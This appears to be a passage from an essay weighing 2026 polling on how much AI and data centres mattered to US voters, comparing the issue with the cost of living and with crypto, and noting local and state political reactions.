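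Polls from 2026 disagree about how prominent AI has become. In NBC's exit poll, which Stanciuc also cites, 56% of voters rated AI and data centres as a crucial or major factor in their choice of candidate for Congress. That figure almost certainly overstates how many votes the issue decided, because people can call any number of things a major factor, and the question combined AI with data centres, which brought in concerns about electricity bills.

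An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC is more useful because it also asked about other issues. Sanders and Catalini (2026) reported in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* that about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress. About eight in ten said the same of lowering the cost of living, and seven in ten of ending the war with Iran. AI ranked level with another prominent issue, investigating the Trump administration. Peoples and Sanders (2026) reported in *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington* that about two-thirds of voters in the same poll named healthcare among their top issues for the election.

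Congressional staff had expected much less interest. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% chose AI and data centres, against 93% for inflation and the cost of living. The staff may have underestimated AI, or interest may have grown over the summer. But they were also answering a stricter question, since an issue can matter to half the country without being among anyone's top three.

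On this evidence, AI ranks well behind the economy as a voter concern, and probably well ahead of crypto. AI is also tied to the economy in a way that crypto mostly wasn't. A voter may oppose a data centre because of her electricity bill but tell a pollster that her top issue is the cost of living. Counting only people who name AI therefore understates the risk to politicians who support the industry.

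AI companies might still follow crypto's course on questions that few people notice. Most voters will never read a law that decides which court hears complaints about AI models, and such a law brings no noise or water use to their town. Local officials can't expect a proposed data centre at the edge of town to go unnoticed, as the mayor of Piqua found out.

Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, so a politician in either party could gain by opposing the industry. Abbott's decision to stop permits in September suggests that Republicans had noticed this before they lost Texas.
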